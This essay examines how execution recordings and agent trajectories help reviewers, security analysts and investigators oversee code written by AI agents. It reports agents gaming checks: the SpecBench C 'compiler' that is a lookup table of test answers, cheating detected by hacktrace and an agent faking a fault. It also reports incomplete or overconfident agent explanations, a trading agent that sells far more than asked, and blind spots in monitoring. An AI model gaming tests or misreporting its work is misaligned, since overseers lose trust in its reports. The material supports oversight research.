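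On these applications, current agents can repair nearly every bug that someone points out to them, but they have trouble noticing bugs themselves. A recording could help an agent notice a strange value in a run, such as a total that drops twice. The agent would first have to produce a run in which a payment times out, though, and a debugger doesn't help it think of trying that.

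## What a recording can and cannot show someone overseeing AI-written software

Even if coding agents find and fix most bugs, somebody still has to approve the software they write, and somebody has to explain it when it fails. These people may not have read the code, and they may have good reason not to rely on the agent's own account of it. What they need to know depends on their job:

| Overseer | What they need to know |
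|---|---|
| Reviewer of a change | Whether the change does what the agent reports, including in situations the tests leave out |
| Security analyst | Whether the program does anything harmful or lets an attacker misuse it |
| Incident investigator | What the program did on one occasion, and why |
| Auditor | Whether the team really made the checks it claims, on the version that customers use |

The investigator can get an answer most directly from a recording, because the question is about a single run. The others mostly want to know how the program behaves in general, so they also have to decide which runs to record.

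### Checking an agent's explanation

A reviewer can turn an agent's explanation into predictions about one run, such as which functions the program will call and what values they will return. The reviewer then records that run and checks each prediction against the recording. Searching the recording for things the explanation left out is also worthwhile, because an explanation can be incomplete even if everything it mentions is right.

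In *How to Verify AI Agent Assertions Using Runtime Context*, Smith wanted to know which tasks one of a router's programs repeats while the router is idle. The program manages the router's case, including the fans and lights. Codex listed 5 tasks after reading the source code, and 24 when pressed. A five-minute recording showed 12 tasks, 5 of which were missing from the longer list. Of the 24 listed tasks, 17 did not run during the recording.

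The agent had missed the five functions because their names don't appear in the program's main loop. Other parts of the program store function addresses at startup, and the loop calls the functions at those addresses. Smith notes that the incomplete list looked as authoritative as a complete one would have.

The 17 absent tasks were harder to interpret, since a task that runs once an hour could easily be missing from a five-minute recording. Smith therefore made a second recording that began when the router started. It showed that one task ran only the first time a router booted, and that the build process had replaced several others with empty functions. The agent had attributed all of these absences to a "different initialization path."

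Smith works for Undo and chose a program that supports many kinds of router, so its source code is an unusually poor guide to what any one router does. The two lists also have different uses, since a developer who wants to change a task needs to know that it exists, even if it didn't run today.

A recording can also expose a false assumption behind a proposed repair. In *How Time Travel Debugging Tames Complex Codebases and Overconfident AI*, Croft-White describes using Claude Code on a fault in the MySQL database that made a query return no results. Claude's patch depended on finding a subquery, a query inside another query. The debugger showed that MySQL had already replaced the subquery by then, so the patch's condition was false.

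Croft-White, who also works for Undo, then used the recording to find the real cause and wrote a patch that fixed the query but broke other tests. The recording showed what went wrong in one query, but not which other queries relied on the same code. Recordings of the failing tests led to a narrower patch. MySQL's developers had already made a similar but more general fix, because they knew of other cases Croft-White had not seen.

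### A program designed to mislead

Security analysts often examine programs without the source code, and sometimes the author has tried to hide what the program does. Like an analyst studying malicious software, an overseer who distrusts a coding agent can't count on an honest explanation from the code's author.

Huang (2026), in *Time Travel Debugging with Codex*, tested whether recordings help an agent with such a program. Huang, who works for the security company SpecterOps, took the program from a reverse-engineering competition, in which contestants work out what a program does from its compiled form. The program displays a keypad and reveals a secret text when someone enters the right 25-digit code. Its developers had disguised the order in which its parts run.

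Codex attempted the puzzle twice, using the same model. Both times it could read the compiled program, run it and insert code to observe it. On the second attempt, it could also make and search recordings with Microsoft's Time Travel Debugging. Without recordings, it worked for 1 hour 51 minutes. It eventually forced the program to display its success message and guessed the secret from part of what appeared on the screen, but the guess was wrong, though it looked plausible.

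With recordings, Codex found the correct answer in 50 minutes. The recordings showed that pressing OK made the program compare one stored number with a fixed value. Each key press had added an amount to that number, which depended on the digit and its position. If *c*ᵢ(*d*) is the amount for digit *d* in position *i*, and *t* is the fixed value, the right code has to satisfy

*c*₁(*d*₁) + *c*₂(*d*₂) + … + *c*₂₅(*d*₂₅) = *t*

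There are 10²⁵ possible codes, far too many to try, but only 25 × 10 = 250 different amounts. Codex read these from the recordings and used a standard solver to find digits that gave the right sum. It then entered the code into the unmodified program, which accepted it.

That last step made the answer trustworthy. In the session without recordings, Codex had changed the program's path, so it was no longer observing the program's normal behavior. Huang calls the experiment a case study because it covers one puzzle, with one attempt using recordings and one without. SpecterOps did the work through a partnership with OpenAI, which makes Codex. The puzzle also confirmed the right answer when Codex found it. An analyst looking for hidden behavior gets no such confirmation and may not know which inputs would trigger that behavior.

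### Code that only satisfies its tests

An agent can pass a test without doing the task the test is meant to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features.

In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler for the C language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Traces of a real compiler and this one would differ roughly as follows:

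```
Real compiler                   Lookup table
read the source code            read the source code
split it into symbols           calculate a short code from the text
work out its structure          find that code in the table
generate instructions           copy the stored result
write the output                write the output
```

To look for this kind of shortcut, a reviewer can record a passing test and check whether the program did the work the task should require. The reviewer can then change the input slightly and record another run. *TestJack* (2026), which includes a checklist for auditing coding tests, recommends such small changes when a program seems to treat the test inputs as special cases. If the input were changed to a program that prints 8 instead of 7, a real compiler would go through almost the same steps, but the lookup table would find no match.

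The changed input or a glance at the source file would expose this cheat without a recording. A trace is more useful when the shortcut is a few lines in a large program, because it shows which lines produced the answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate cheating was rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from a combined table. A trace of any visible test would have shown the program doing genuine work. The reviewer would have to think of a query that combines the features before a trace could help show where the column got lost.

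The largest gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's agents would probably do better than the early-2026 ones in this experiment. However, reviewers are also least likely to think of every important combination in larger programs.

### Reconstructing a failure after deployment

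An incident investigator can use a recording only if the recorder was running before the failure and something triggered it to save the recording, along with the exact version of the program. The investigator starts from the wrong result and works backwards to its cause, as the shop's developer did with the price of 81. They then need to find out which other customers the fault affected, usually by searching ordinary logs, because the recording covers only one case.

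A crash can trigger the save, as in Facebook's system, but the shop would have needed an automatic check, such as comparing each charge with the price the customer saw.

The recorder also has to save the right part of the run before newer data overwrites it. Microsoft's *Time Travel Debugging* describes a mode that keeps only the most recent part of a recording, up to 2 GB by default and 32 GB at most. At the gigabyte per second that one user reported, this would cover 2 seconds by default and about half a minute at most. The shop's accountant noticed the wrong prices weeks later, when the relevant part of such a recording would already have been overwritten.

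Undo advertises a case in which Palo Alto Networks, a maker of firewalls, used its recording tool to resolve a long-standing defect in 15 minutes. Undo sells the tool, so the case may not be typical. Even if it is, the figure applies only when the investigator has a recording of the failure.

### Comparing an old program with its replacement

When an agent translates a program into another language, the old version can serve as a detailed guide to what the new one should do. According to *CodeMeepo* (2026), practitioners say most of the cost of such a project is in establishing that the new code behaves like the old, not in writing it.

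An rr recording of the old program can't be replayed with the new one, because it works only with the original instructions. The internal steps of the two programs will also differ, even if both are correct. An overseer therefore has to compare what goes in and out:

1. Record everything the old program receives from outside and everything it sends.
2. Give the new program the same inputs, including the same replies from other services.
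3. Compare the results and the order of outside actions, such as payments.
4. Where they differ, trace both programs to find out why.

Sumner used tests instead of recordings to compare the two versions of Bun. Prisma, a company that uses Bun, looked more narrowly at how the new version behaved under its own workload. It adopted a preview release because that build passed its tests and another build failed them.

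*When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) applies the comparison to files written in PHP, a language for websites. A model modernizes each file, and the researchers check the result against the original file's behavior. *Kaizen* (2026) goes further in testing models that translate scientific programs from code for graphics processors to code for ordinary ones. It automatically generates many variants of the original program and compares each with its translation, so it is more likely to catch a model that can translate only a familiar version.

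All these methods treat the old behavior as correct. *CodeMeepo* warns that automatically generated checks can record a defect as if it were the specification. If the shop tested a new checkout against its old recordings, a version that correctly charged 90 after a timeout would fail.

A recording can also capture a moment that nobody meant to preserve. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes agents that rebuild applications from records of how they look and behave. One original application displayed a number that counted up, and the reference screenshot happened to catch it at "104+." The agent wrote "104+" into the new application as fixed text, with no code for counting.

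Intended improvements also make comparisons harder. Willison reports that Bun's developers claimed more than 2,900 bug fixes in Bun 1.4, the first stable release after the translation, which also added many features. Comparing it with the last stable version in the old language would reveal many differences, and a person would have to decide which were mistakes.

### A record of the agent that wrote the code

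A recording of the fake compiler shows that it looks up its answers, but not where those answers came from. To find that out, the overseer needs a record of the agent's instructions, the model's replies, the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record the agent's trajectory and compares it to the execution trace of an ordinary program.

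The agent's record would show Codex running the test programs through the existing compiler to collect the answers. More usefully, it would show that Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same session, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the session chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. An overseer who knew this could go back to the genuine compiler.

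The two kinds of record answer different questions:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| How did this customer's price become 81? | Recording of the program |
| Did the agent change or skip any tests? | Record of the agent |
| Did the agent test the real program or an imitation? | Record of the agent |
| Does the program contact any unexpected services when it runs? | Recording of the program |
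| Why is the discount inside the loop? | Record of the agent, if it gave a reason |

Luu's agent, which faked a fault in an artificial browser environment, is an example of testing an imitation.

AgentStepper (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for the coding agent itself. It displays the agent's exchanges with the model next to its tool calls, and saves a copy of the code after each call. A developer can pause the agent before any step and edit the next instruction or command. In Hutter and Pradel's study, one agent added new code to a finance program, then got stuck applying the same change to an existing file over and over, which the final code alone would not have shown.

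The researchers tested AgentStepper with 12 people, some of whom used ordinary logs instead. The success rate for finding bugs in the agents' own software was 60% with AgentStepper and 17% with logs, but scores on questions about what an agent had done were similar, at 67% and 64%. The study is small and its larger gain is relevant to people who build agents, so it provides little evidence that the tool helps someone who only wants to know how an agent produced a piece of code.

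*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses its next step, and can later replay part of the run. In one example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. A developer adds a limit to the trading tool and wants to check that it works. If the developer ran the agent again, the model might not repeat its mistake. Chronicle instead sends the model's recorded order for 1,000 shares to the new version of the tool, which should refuse it.

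The resulting tests failed on the faulty tools and passed on the repaired ones in all six incidents the researchers tried. However, they had written the incidents, repairs and tests together and used a simulated model, so the results show that the method works as designed but not how many real failures it would catch. Chronicle also doesn't record what happens inside a tool. If the trading tool miscalculated the number of shares, a developer would need an ordinary debugger or a recording of the tool's own execution.

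An agent's record usually ends when it delivers the code, before real customers use the program, and a recording of the program starts after the decisions that shaped it. Even together, they may not explain everything. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of coding agents and can locate where they diverge, but it does not explain exactly why a particular run failed. Any reasons the agent gives are also model output, so an overseer should check them against what the agent did.

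### One run out of many

The checkout always charges the right price unless a payment request times out, so a reviewer could study a hundred recordings of normal orders without finding the fault. If the fault occurs in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance that *n* recordings include it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one order in 1,000 times out, a hundred recordings would have only a 9.5% chance of including a timeout. The reviewer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In practice the number would be higher, because timeouts tend to cluster when a service has trouble, and some faults appear only on a certain date or for a certain kind of customer.

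Chawla and Koul measured a similar limit. They made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, each of which might introduce a fault, and their tests caught 51. No test based on the same recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision anyway. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored. The tests blocked the original unsafe action every time, so they were good at preventing a repeat of the same incident but much less informative about new ones.

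A mathematical proof can cover every run, but only for the rule somebody wrote down. Where no proof exists, an overseer can deliberately make services fail and try unusual inputs, record those runs, and check which parts of the code no recording has reached. These recordings can still miss faults that depend on an unexpected combination of lines, even if each line appears in a recording.

Records of agents have the same weakness. Huo and colleagues point out that a single run may not show how an agent usually behaves, because it can take different steps the next time it gets the same request.

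### Recording can change the run and expose private data

A program may behave differently while being recorded, partly because recording slows it down. If Microsoft's recorder starts the program, the program also gets administrator rights, which may change what it does. Microsoft recommends having the recorder wait for the program to start normally, which avoids the problem with rights but not the slowdown.

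Software could also be designed to behave well when it detects that someone is watching. An overseer can check for this by comparing the program's outputs and network traffic with and without the recorder. A match is reassuring but doesn't rule out a difference in some other run.

The more complete a recording is, the more private data it is likely to contain. Microsoft warns that its recordings capture the contents of memory and may include personal or security-related information. A recording of the checkout could contain customers' names and addresses, and the shop's password for the payment service. Sending the recording to an outside auditor or an AI company would share that information too.

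Chronicle can remove secrets before it saves anything because it stores separate messages and can preserve their structure. This is harder with a recording of a whole program. Replay depends on the exact original inputs, so blanking out a name could send the program down a different path. The shop could record only tests with invented customers, but then it would have no recording of a fault that occurs only with real orders. Limiting who can open the recordings and deleting them soon would reduce the risk, but deletion would also make it less likely that the right recording still exists when an accountant finds a problem.

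Legal rules on record-keeping may require something different from these recordings. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. It covers systems that are themselves AI, such as one that screens job applicants. An ordinary program doesn't become an AI system because a model wrote it, so the article doesn't require a recording of the checkout. Where it does apply, it requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, which is much less than they would need to replay a run.

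### When an AI reads the trace

Few overseers will read a trace with millions of steps, so they will probably rely on an AI to summarize it, and the summary may be wrong even when the trace is exact. AgentStepper already uses a language model to condense each event into a sentence, though a developer can still open the full message.

One safeguard is to make the AI link each statement in its summary to a moment in the recording, as Undo's product does with bookmarks. A person can then check a few of the statements. This works well for catching false statements but not omissions, because an event left out of the summary has no link to follow.

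Another approach is to limit what the AI sees. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes an AI judge that receives execution traces and a public description of the task but never the source code, so it can't mistake a reassuring comment in the code for evidence. Its instructions also include "you must not reason about what the code probably contains."

To test for a security flaw, another model sends the program an input that contains a unique marker. If the marker appears in a command that the program tries to run, an attacker could probably put harmful text there too. The system intercepts the command before it can do damage. The judge can use a trace to check whether the marker reached the command, and is much less likely to get this wrong than to misjudge whether the program is safe in general.

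A trace can also be misleading. Croft-White used a MySQL log of how the database rearranges queries. The log helped locate the fault, but it also showed a query that MySQL would have rejected as invalid. Croft-White thinks this may be an intermediate form that the database never runs. A program's log of its own behavior is only as accurate as the code that writes it, so an overseer who suspects the program should prefer a recording made from outside it.

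### Exact steps and unknown purposes

People who oversee AI could also examine the model that wrote the code. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a neural network mean. Anyone who runs a model can record those calculations exactly, as they can the steps of an ordinary program. But the network's numbers have no labels, while a trace of the checkout shows a variable called "total" and a function that applies a discount.

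*hacktrace* (2026) trained simple detectors to recognize when Qwen3-8B, a small model, was cheating on the tests for programming problems. The detectors used the model's internal numbers as it wrote code. On problems whose prompts didn't permit cheating, they scored an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random case of cheating as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

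Cheating was rare when nothing in the prompt encouraged it, at 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, or about 36. Suppose a detector caught 95% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest attempts. It would raise about 34 correct alarms and 198 false ones. An overseer would have to look at the code, and perhaps run it, to tell the correct alarms from the false ones. The researchers also relied on observable behavior to train the detectors, since another model had labeled the examples of cheating by examining the finished files and test results.

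Recordings therefore give an overseer firmer evidence of what a program did, while a model's internal states might one day give better evidence of what the model was trying to do. Even a program's helpful labels come from whoever wrote it, so an agent can give a function a misleading name. The second discount in the checkout could be a mistake, an apology to customers who had to wait, or a deliberate way to undercharge a friend whose connection always fails. The trace would be the same in all three cases, so the overseer would have to check what the shop asked for and what the agent did when it wrote the code.
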